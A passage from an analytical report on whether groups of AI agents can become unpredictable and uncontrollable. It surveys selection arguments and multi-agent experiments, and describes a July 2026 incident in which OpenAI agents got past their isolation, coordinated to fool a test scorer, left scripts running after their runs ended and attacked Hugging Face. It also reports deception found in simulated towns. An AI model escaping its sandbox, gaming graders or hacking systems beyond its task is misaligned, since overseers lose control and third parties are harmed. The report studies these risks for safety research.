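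In reply, a defender of the theory cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though the company and its regulator both had procedures that should have prevented it. The accident shows that several controls can fail together, as layers of defence running on the same model might well do. But it doesn't show that failures build up over time, and this one led to better checks, because the regulator grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

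Petillo's more general reply is that a more intelligent system is also more complex, and that it becomes harder to control faster than its means of control improve. One comment expresses this as

*y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*

where *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, with positive values being good. The exponent *a* is the rate at which the power to control the system grows, and *b* is the rate at which the amount to be controlled grows. If *b* is larger than *a*, then *y* is positive only when *x* is below 1. The comment suggests that such an AI would be too weak to do anything important, such as preventing others from building dangerous AIs.

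The formula does not support this, because its units are arbitrary and it doesn't specify how capable an AI with *x* = 1 would be. The result also depends on control starting with no advantage over complexity. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.1, doubling the first term keeps *y* positive until *x* reaches 1,024. So even if complexity eventually outgrows control, a system might become very capable first, and it could choose to stop there.

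Ellen and others in the discussion agree that the theory depends on premise 5, which remains undecided. Petillo says that proving it is beyond the scope of his summary, which is meant only to show that the theory is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to a proof, Ellen replied that the argument takes a long time to convey, and gave an informal outline. Petillo also says that the claim that complexity outgrows control depends on mathematics beyond his understanding. Landry appeals to a theorem about what programs can determine about arbitrary other programs. Like the theorem on detecting harm, it does not rule out systems that people design to be easy to check.

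Premise 5 is also stronger than step 2 requires. It covers every possible system, so a single workable design would refute it. Step 2 could still be true of the systems companies actually build, if new variants usually spread before any overseer learned to recognise them.

### Selection through competition

Petillo has another answer to the idea that an AI could limit itself to stay controllable. He argues that somebody else would then build an AI without those limits, which would make the safe one irrelevant. This may well be true, but it makes substrate-needs convergence depend on competition, when the theory is supposed to apply even to a single AI with no rivals.

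*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, relies on competition from the start. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI agents could easily meet all three. For example, one company might tell its agents never to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will probably make more money, and other companies will copy them. People will also switch off an agent less often if they have come to depend on it.

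Hendrycks says that any similarity between generations is enough to meet the second condition, and cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait *z* changes from one generation to the next. If *w* is the number of successors an agent leaves and w̄ is its average, then

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of differences between agents and their successors. Suppose half of the agents are hard to switch off (*z* = 1) and leave 1.1 successors each, while the other half are easy to switch off (*z* = 0) and leave 0.9. If successors always resemble their predecessors, the second term is zero, and the share of agents that are hard to switch off rises from 50% to 55%. But if one in ten successors of the agents that are hard to switch off is easy to switch off, the second term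 is −0.055 and the share falls from 50% to 49.5%. So selection can have some effect even if successors resemble their predecessors only a little, but the favoured trait may still fail to spread.

Hendrycks's argument does not depend on premise 5, because companies fully able to control their agents might still loosen the controls one by one to keep up with their rivals. Since the argument relies on this rivalry, Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so thwart natural selection. Landry, by contrast, thinks selection would continue among the components of a single system.

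People also do much of the selecting, and they could favour safe agents. Hendrycks grants that companies have some economic incentives to make AI safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. He cites the history of AI as evidence. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The self-taught systems that later replaced such programs were more capable but much harder to understand.

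*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and gives an example directly relevant to step 2. AIs might help people develop new AIs that are more intelligent but less interpretable. People would then lose some control over how the AIs work inside, even if no AI intended this. If customers keep choosing the most capable systems, each generation of agents could be harder for an overseer to understand than the one before.

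### What selection makes predictable

Selection can also make some forecasts easier. Hendrycks points out that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity. He thinks people can likewise predict some traits of future AIs without knowing how anyone will build them. An overseer might foresee that agents that are hard to switch off will become more common, even if it couldn't predict which ones.

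Substrate-needs convergence is a forecast of a very large-scale outcome, so if it is correct, any agent that understands it can foresee how the system will end up. This counts against step 2, at least for that outcome. The theory more directly supports the conclusion that humans would lose control, since it implies that nobody could prevent the outcome even if everyone saw it coming.

Shorter-term forecasts would be harder. An overseer that expects growth-promoting components to spread still doesn't know whether the next one will be a note about computing time, a trick for passing inspections or a new kind of chip. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Although it was easy to guess in the 1990s that more useful browsers would replace less useful ones, hardly anyone could have guessed that Microsoft would abandon Internet Explorer for a browser built on the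 same technology as one from Google, which did not exist for most of that decade.

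## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI formed a large group that nobody had planned, in the best-documented case of its kind. The agents wrote down much of their reasoning about the group, and OpenAI kept the records, so investigators could compare what the agents believed with what was happening.

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined the records at OpenAI's premises in July and August.

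### How the group formed

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into that way, which the designers had not intended.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some of them got past their isolation and began leaving messages for one another. An agent stuck on an impossible task started the main message board late on 8 July by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the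 rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of what the agents shared was about how to cheat. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they took four hours to find a trick that would have let them work out the flags on every task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next five days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

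### Rules and coordinators

The agents soon developed rules for sharing resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and they called the agent in charge of a resource its "owner". In one team, only the owner was supposed to change a shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate with a copy looked up what the team had done in a similar case. It announced a countdown to give others time to veto, then restored the file. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

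The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Some inventions spread because agents copied them. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others used its mailbox and made their own. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

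A few agents became coordinators. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder and much more of its budget left. The founder sent this successor a file of findings and handed over its work. The successor organised hundreds of agents and gave out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to the successor.

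Projects could also outlive the agents that started them. On 9 July one agent suggested that agents near the end of their runs could learn about the scorer by leaving behind a script that would report to the board after they submitted their answers. Several tried it, but interest faded, and the agent that had suggested it removed its own script before submitting. The successor later read the early reports, appointed new owners for the project and told them to recruit volunteers. On 11 July a volunteer's script sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

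Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the researchers studied.

### What the agents knew about the group

Even the founder misunderstood how the group had formed. It seems to have believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, without realising how much its own messages had inspired them. It also did not know that other agents had started a smaller board five hours earlier.

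The board quickly became too large for agents to follow in full. By the evening of 9 July, a list of its top-level entries took up 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at four characters per token. Agents therefore relied on searches, messages addressed to them and what others told them.

They also made several wrong forecasts. An agent's working environment sometimes crashed and restarted, and the agents wanted to know when this would happen next because they hoped a restart would load an easier version of their task. They blamed a shortage of memory until many agents reported restarts without one. One agent then predicted the time of the next wave of restarts on very little evidence and was wrong. Large waves around midnight on 10 July surprised the agents. Another agent assumed that the next wave would follow after a similar interval and persuaded others to hurry their experiments,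 but no wave came then.

These forecasts were mostly about OpenAI's computers, so they are weak evidence that the agents could not predict the group. There is some circumstantial evidence that the agents' own tampering caused some of the restarts. If it did, part of what the agents failed to foresee was the effect of their own behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues do not describe any agent that predicted this. Even the successor, which had organised much of the earlier work, had not treated access to Hugging Face as a priority, and other agents coordinated most of the attack.

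Once the change had begun, however, it was easy to see. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack. An overseer reading them as they arrived could probably have raised the alarm on 11 July, even if it could not have predicted the attack on 8 July.

The agents do not seem to have foreseen that they would stop, either. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same time, and by early that morning all 11 of the attack's main coordinators were gone. The cause is unknown, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the group shut the agents down, because they found no messages about many agents running out of budget together.

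So the agents understood local arrangements fairly well, such as who owned a file and whether a HOLD applied, but not what the group as a whole would do. This fits step 2 of the argument, that no part can predict the whole. It does not show that prediction was impossible, because no agent had the job of forecasting the group's behaviour, and nobody knows how well a dedicated forecaster would have done.

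### Agents that refused

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent obeyed.

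A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. This case counts against the hope that well-behaved agents will warn people about the group they belong to, although OpenAI had apparently given these agents no obvious way to report a problem.

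### When the group's rules bind its members

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the agents created an order that then constrained them, which he calls "self-transcendence". A queue, for example, exists only because people stand in it, yet each new arrival has to go to the back. Similarly, agents that joined the board late found rules, projects and commitments that they had not made but treated as reasons to act.

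His clearest example is an agent that promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. "We should obey collective," it reasoned. It then tried to delay, but apparently agreed after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues are not sure whether the experiment went ahead. Grinbaum also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

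If Grinbaum is right, a forecaster would have needed to know what this agent had promised and to whom, as well as its model and original task, to predict its behaviour. But commitments can also make agents easier to predict, because an agent that respects a HOLD will leave the file alone. His reading is therefore better evidence that a group can change what its members do than that the members can't predict what the group will do.

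Grinbaum thinks people will misunderstand such groups because the records are too long to read and people retell them as a story with a founding moment and a leader. He compares this to an ancient Jewish story in which 200 fallen angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. In July, an overseer looking for a leader would probably have picked the successor, and might therefore have paid too little attention to the agents coordinating the attack.

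### Good coordination on a false belief

Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents to people in disasters, drawing on crisis informatics, the study of how people communicate in emergencies. When people lose their usual ways of communicating, they gather on whatever channel still works, make up rules for using it and often make sacrifices to help strangers. Simon finds similar behaviour in the July incident and in an earlier one that began in May. In the earlier incident, OpenAI agents doing web research made about 17,000 edits to a nearly abandoned programming wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The two cases are not independent, since both involved agents from the same developer.

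Simon's most useful point is that a group can coordinate well without having accurate beliefs or staying within its authorised limits. He uses "belief" to mean a claim that the agents stated and acted on, whether or not they had any inner conviction. The agents divided up work, checked one another's results and passed on what they learned, but much of this effort went into defeating a check that did not exist.

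Their agreement added no evidence for the check, because the agents had read about it in the same paper or heard about it on the board, and then confirmed it to one another. Signatures could show who had sent a message but not whether it was true. Simon suggests that signatures might even help a false belief spread, because agents would have more reason to trust its source.

The belief was also hard to test, because submitting a flag ended an agent's run. An agent that submitted a flag it had worked out by the trick could not come back and tell the others whether it had passed. Volunteers left scripts behind partly to recover this information. OpenAI knew how it had set up the scorer, so on this point an outsider knew more than all the agents together.

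Outsiders also misunderstood the group. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Platformer later said that the investigation had corrected this account. The investigators used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The July report was therefore partly right but missed the more common motive.

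### Whether the agents were "rogue"

The agents, which headlines have called "rogue", were clearly doing things that nobody had authorised. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". There is much less evidence that they had turned to aims of their own, which "rogue" can also suggest. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators had classified, 97 showed interest in the scorer, which they hoped to fool to pass OpenAI's test. They often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, but only rarely about hiding from people.

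The agents' willingness to cooperate may have come from training. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases. Simon reports OpenAI's view that the habit of opening unauthorised channels came from training in which several agents worked together. If training rewarded sharing, that would help explain why the agents shared, but not why they settled on these particular rules or why hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face on the same day.

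Critics also blame poor security. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* refers to alleged weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, was puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed what was happening. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

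Cotra, one of the investigators, takes the incident more seriously. Giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The critics may be right that better security would have prevented the attack, which would make it weaker evidence that people cannot control groups of agents. It would not change what the agents failed to foresee.

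### A small group with one owner

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI for their investigation. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000. They relied heavily on that model to read the transcripts and think it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

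They also needed three visits to see most of what had happened. The transcripts they had on the first two covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the final set covered a little over 90%. Even with OpenAI's help, reconstructing a few days of activity took weeks.

Reconstructing what the agents did was possible only because OpenAI owned the models and kept the logs. The megasystem Susan Schneider describes would be harder to reconstruct because competing companies would hold its records. The OpenAI group was also small, with 1,200 agents over several days, compared with about 30,000 at any one time on Anthropic's internal platform. It was not a self-directing civilisation, because OpenAI set its tasks, supplied its computers and determined how long its runs lasted.

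People could also stop it, though not always for long. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, but new agents were messaging one another by 8 July. Hugging Face locked the remaining attackers out on 13 July, after most of the group had stopped running. A later set of agents found the main board and began using its system of signatures. According to OpenAI, agents also broke into more of the company's own systems between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model that most of them ran on.

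## Experiments with populations of AI agents

The July incident happened only once, so nobody can tell how much of it would happen again. In an experiment, researchers can run the same group many times, test its members separately, and check whether someone who knew the members well could have forecast what the group would do. Nearly all of these experiments put the forecaster outside the group, so they test step 2 only indirectly.

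### A convention that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language-model agents play the *naming game*. In each game, two randomly selected agents each choose a name from a list of single letters. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points, and otherwise each loses 50. Each agent sees a record of its last five games, but its instructions do not mention that it belongs to a larger population.

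Most of the groups had 24 agents and ten letters to choose from. At first, partners rarely chose the same letter. An agent that matched its partner usually kept its letter, and one that didn't usually switched to its partner's. A letter with a small lead therefore gained users, and soon the whole group used it. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed on a letter by about the 15th round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

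An existing mathematical model of the game predicted that a convention would form and roughly how quickly. It also implied that every letter was equally likely to win, but some letters won much more often than others, even with AI models that showed no clear preference among the ten letters at the start.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. Agents running on the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, consistent with chance. By the third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, and M later became the more common convention. The agents' reactions to failure explain part of this. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q next only 45.1% of the time.

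Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. This is true of agents with empty memories, but a developer could find the uneven reactions by giving a single agent different histories and recording its choices. The difficulty is that the number of histories grows quickly with the number of letters. Five past games have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories with two letters and 100⁵, or ten billion, with ten.

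They also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a settled convention, by adding agents that always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of the group was enough. With the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any of these added agents. A forecast based on the human figure could therefore have been much too high or much too low.

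### Forecasting 1,000 agents from measurements of one

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tests whether measurements of single agents can predict the behavior of a whole group. It simulates a social network of 1,000 agents, all running on the same small model. A few agents start by sharing a political post. The others learn how many of the accounts they follow have shared it, then decide whether to share it too. The cascade ends when no new agents share the post.

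Before making their forecasts, Baumann and Starnini measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares the post when *m* of the *k* accounts it follows have done so. They asked the model 200 times for each combination. An agent gets another chance to share each time one more of its contacts does, so the probability that it has shared by the time *m* of them have is

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

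For example, if an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after the first contact and a 30% chance after the second, its total chance of sharing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into standard equations for cascades on networks and calculated the final number of sharers without running the agents as a group.

The forecasts closely matched the real cascades, including the points where a few more early sharers made a post spread through most of the network. On one sparse network, about 16 initial sharers were enough to spread a post about gun rights to roughly 730 agents, as the equations predicted. Such a cascade might surprise someone who had watched only one agent, but it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because its size can be derived without simulating it.

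The forecasts worked only when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had. If 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini used an average response that ignored the number of contacts, the forecast missed the jump for the gun-rights post on the sparse network and was too low by up to half the population. For the other three posts, it was too high.

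These agents were much simpler than the ones in the July incident. They had no memory and answered one yes-or-no question. Baumann and Starnini therefore say that close agreement should be expected once the measurements include everything the agents respond to. Agents with notes, tools and long conversations respond to far more. Even here, the measurements took about two million queries for each post, mostly because a few agents had very many contacts. A single cascade takes several thousand queries at most, so the forecasts save work only if somebody reuses the measurements many times.

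### The right mix of outcomes, but not the right group

Agents that exchange reasons are harder to forecast. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran 9,600 groups, each normally with 32 agents, that discussed a maths problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others. In the fitted model, the probability that an agent takes a given side in the next round is

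1/(1 + e^(−*h*))

where *h* adds up the agent's own leaning and the pressure from its contacts, with different weights for friendly and unfriendly ones.

The model predicted the agents' later opinions from their first opinions alone with 61 to 77% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. It did about as well with groups of 64 agents that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol with a model from another company, DeepSeek.

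The model did better at predicting how often each kind of group outcome would occur. El and colleagues sorted the groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. The predicted share of each type was off by an average of about three percentage points for maths problems and five for political statements. But when they ran the same group four times, with identical agents, ties and question, the runs often ended in different types of outcome because of randomness in the agents' output.

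Knowing how often each outcome occurs can be enough for an insurer, which needs to know how many houses will burn down, not which ones. It could also be enough for an overseer if an AI civilisation consisted of thousands of separate groups. But if all the agents were part of one connected discussion, there would be only one outcome, and the frequencies would give the overseer only a probability for it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also uses repeated runs, to test whether early choices change what the whole group finally recommends.

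Modelling each agent more accurately would not necessarily make the group predictable. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) points out that a simulation of a group builds each round on its own earlier predictions, so an error in predicting one agent can affect the forecasts for its neighbours. In data from El and colleagues, information about neighbours' opinions improved forecasts of both individuals and groups, but the benefit for groups varied with the setting.

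Testing only small groups of agents can also make an overseer too optimistic about large ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses games in which each agent gains by being selfish, but all of them lose if everyone is selfish. Over many generations, agents copied the strategies that scored best. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and the group's welfare collapsed. In groups of four, cooperative strategies survived much better in two of the three games.

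### Emergence AI's simulated worlds

The company Emergence AI gave its agents much more freedom. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents can talk, trade, steal, set fire to buildings and vote on new rules, using more than 120 tools. They die if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. In four versions of the town, all the agents ran on the same model, and in the fifth they ran on a mixture of models. The five versions were otherwise identical at the start.

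| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, all dead within four days | Rose quickly until the collapse | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Few | None |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, with frequent disagreement |

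*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026), an article in Fortune, described the study as five simulations with wildly different results. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each set-up several times, which matters because a single run of each could not show whether the differences came from the models or from chance. They report that the broad outcome was the same each time, though the exact numbers varied. The figures in the table come from one representative run of each set-up.

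The differences between the worlds are therefore mostly evidence about the models. They even suggest that such worlds are fairly predictable, since someone who had watched one Grok world collapse could have forecast that the next would too. It is hard to know how confident to be in this, because "several" runs could be a small number. An outcome with a 70% chance of occurring in each run would still occur in all of three runs about a third of the time.

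The mixed world is a better test of whether a group's behaviour can be predicted from its members. It had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. If each had fared as it did in a world of agents with the same model, the five Gemini and Claude agents would have survived, but only three of the ten agents did. The Grok agents broke explicit rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own world. Even agents with the same model differed greatly. Two of the Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 violations, and the third committed three. These figures come from a single run in which the agents had different roles, so chance or the roles may explain some of the differences.

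Akkil and colleagues think that early data could be enough to forecast how a world will end, because the worlds had clearly diverged within the first week. This is plausible, but they noticed the divergence when they already knew the endings, which is easier than forecasting. A forecaster would also have to track the right behaviours. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed cases of deception, including 18 in which an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

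### Predicting how well a team performs

Forecasters have had some success with the narrower question of how well a team of agents will do a task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with up to four agents in a team. On financial analysis, the best team structure scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, the worst team structure scored 70% lower than a single agent.

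Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a team's score from factors including its model's ability, the number of tools, a single agent's score and how much the agents communicate. For combinations left out of the fitting, it explained 37% of the variance in scores, or 41% with a different measure of the model's ability. It was much better at predicting which of the five team structures would score highest, and was right in 87% of the cases left out, compared with 20% for a random choice.

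A version of the formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36% of the variance, which is most of what the full formula explains. Detailed measurements of how the agents coordinate add very little. Developers can still use some of the patterns. For instance, adding agents tends to make the results worse when one agent can already do more than about 45% of a task set.

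Performance is easier to predict than behaviour because a score is a single number on a task that people have already chosen. Kim and colleagues also averaged each score over 20 to 100 problems, which evens out some of the luck. Predicting a score doesn't require distinguishing between teams that get the same score in different ways, such as by solving the problems or by cheating. Even a perfect forecast of the July agents' scores on their hacking test would not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. If measurable features explain less than half of the variance in scores for teams of up to four, there is little reason to expect them to predict what thousands of agents will decide to do.

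### How far the experiments are from an AI civilisation

Lee and colleagues count a group of agents as a society only if the agents have autonomy, individual objectives and shared rules, and the group is large enough for complex patterns to form. No study they review meets all four conditions. In the naming game, the agents are alike and have no conflicting aims. Another reviewed study simulated 10,000 agents, but they had cooperative aims and the designers fixed the rules. Experiments with competing firms give agents opposed aims, but often include only two agents.

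Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has the scale that laboratory studies lack, but Lee and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell from the public posts how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users tell them what to write. An unexpected trend on the network might therefore reflect users' instructions more than the agents' own behaviour.

Emergence AI's agents could change their own rules and write new tools, which makes them more like a civilisation that extends its own system. But each world had only ten agents, and in the runs that Akkil and colleagues report, the agents added only two tools in total, neither of which was widely used. So these experiments provide little evidence about how predictable a group is while it is changing its own rules and tools.

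### Asking the agents to forecast their own group

The most direct test of step 2 would be to ask agents what their group will do and compare their answers with what happens. No study found so far, including those above, does this. In the naming game, agents try to guess only one player's next choice. The closest thing to a member's forecast comes from the mixed world, where a Claude agent called Lovely analysed 2,110 logged actions on day 12 and published four predictions with probabilities. Akkil and colleagues present this as an example of long-term research by agents rather than a test of foresight.

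The discussion groups that El and colleagues studied would suit this test well because the same group can end in different ways. After two rounds, researchers could pause a group, copy each member, and ask the copies for the probability that the majority will have changed sides by the eighth round. Asking copies would keep the question from influencing the discussion. They could repeat this with groups of 8, 32, 128 and 512 agents.

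The members' forecasts would have to be more accurate than a forecast based only on how often such groups change sides. Suppose 40% do. A forecaster who always gives a probability of 40% has an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24. To estimate how much better anyone could do, the researchers could run each paused group 100 more times and use the share of runs in which the majority changed sides as a forecast. If the average squared error were 0.15 for this forecast and 0.18 for the members' forecasts, the members would have achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over 0.24.

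If that fraction fell towards zero as the groups grew, it would be good evidence that ordinary members can't foresee what a large group will do. Step 2 also covers an overseer inside the system, so the researchers would need to add an agent that reads every message and takes part in the discussion. It could keep its forecasts private in some runs and announce them in others, to test whether announcing them makes them less accurate.

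The repeated runs would also help explain a failure to predict the outcome. If forecasts based on these runs were little better than the 40% forecast, the outcome would depend mostly on chance after the pause, and an outsider would have as much trouble predicting it as the members. But if those forecasts were accurate and every agent inside the group predicted badly, the cause would be limits on what the agents know or can work out. A harder version of the experiment would let the agents change the rules during the discussion, so that forecasters could rely less on what they had learned from earlier groups.

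## When unpredictability becomes loss of control

Step 3 of the argument is that no part can reliably steer what no part can predict. The July incident gives some support to step 2, but step 3 is a separate claim. A thermostat gives reason to doubt it as a general rule, because it controls temperature through feedback, without forecasts. A defender of step 3 therefore has to explain why feedback would fail in an AI civilisation.

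### What control requires

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Wanting the sun to rise, for example, does not give anyone control over the sunrise. Because the definition is about goals, people could control their food supply without controlling every AI agent that helps to deliver it.

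One of the four requirements they list for control is the ability to set goals and replace them when they fail. For example, a tourist who hits heavy traffic on the way to the airport can change the route or book a later flight, but may lose the whole holiday by insisting on the original plan.

Another is a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Any of these three steps can fail. A political party may misread voters because it relies on a poll that is months old. A microphone placed in front of its own speaker picks up the amplified sound, and the sound system amplifies it again until nobody can hear the person talking. A surgeon may make the right decision but operate too late.

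The system also needs enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs it, which Ashby called requisite variety. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that could warm a room in a blizzard won't if someone has set it never to run at full power.

Finally, the goals of the subsystems must fit the goals of the whole. A company whose delivery driver steals the parcels is not in control, even though the driver is. Subsystems can also clash when nobody is cheating. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until they pushed the price of one book above $23 million. Both programs presumably did what their owners had set them to do, but neither seller could sell the book.

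The last two requirements can conflict. Strict rules keep subsystems under control but limit how they can respond to surprises. An agent that needs approval for every step is unlikely to start an unauthorised project, but it may be unable to deal with a fault that occurs when nobody is available to approve a fix.

Control is also always held by someone, and it exists at different levels. An overseer inside an AI civilisation might have firm control of it while people had none. Or people might have no say in how the agents divide up their work but still be able to keep the electricity on and the hospitals open. Step 5, that humans can't reliably steer the system, is alarming only if people lose control over goals like these.

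Some theorists doubt that anyone controls social systems. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can only "perturb" such a system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who can reliably get the outcome they want by perturbing the system controls that outcome. For example, a delivery company doesn't steer its drivers' lorries, but it can offer a bonus for on-time deliveries.

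### Steering without a forecast

A simple calculation shows how well a thermostat can do without a forecast. Suppose a heating and cooling system should keep a room at 20 degrees. Every minute it measures the error *x*, the number of degrees by which the room is too warm or too cold, and removes half of it. Doors, sunshine and visitors then change the temperature by some amount *d*, which nobody can forecast but which is never more than one degree in either direction. The next error is

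*x*(new) = 0.5*x* + *d*

If the room starts at 20 degrees, the error can never exceed two degrees, whatever pattern the disturbances follow, because halving a two-degree error and adding a one-degree disturbance gives two degrees again. Without the thermostat, the disturbances would add up. If each one were a full degree up or down at random, the room would typically be about 10 degrees from its target after 100 minutes.

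So a system can be unpredictable from one minute to the next and still be easy to control, but only if the thermostat's actions have a reliable effect. If somebody wired it backwards, so that each minute it added half the error instead of removing it, an error of one degree would grow to more than 50 degrees in ten minutes, even with no disturbances.

This makes the general form of step 3 false. A defender could still say that nobody would know the effects of their own interventions in an AI civilisation. For example, if an overseer in the naming-game experiments had added the share of dissenting agents that usually works with people, it might have had no effect on one group and far more effect than it needed on another. But the overseer could have added a few agents at a time and watched what happened, which is also feedback.

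### Ashby's law in numbers

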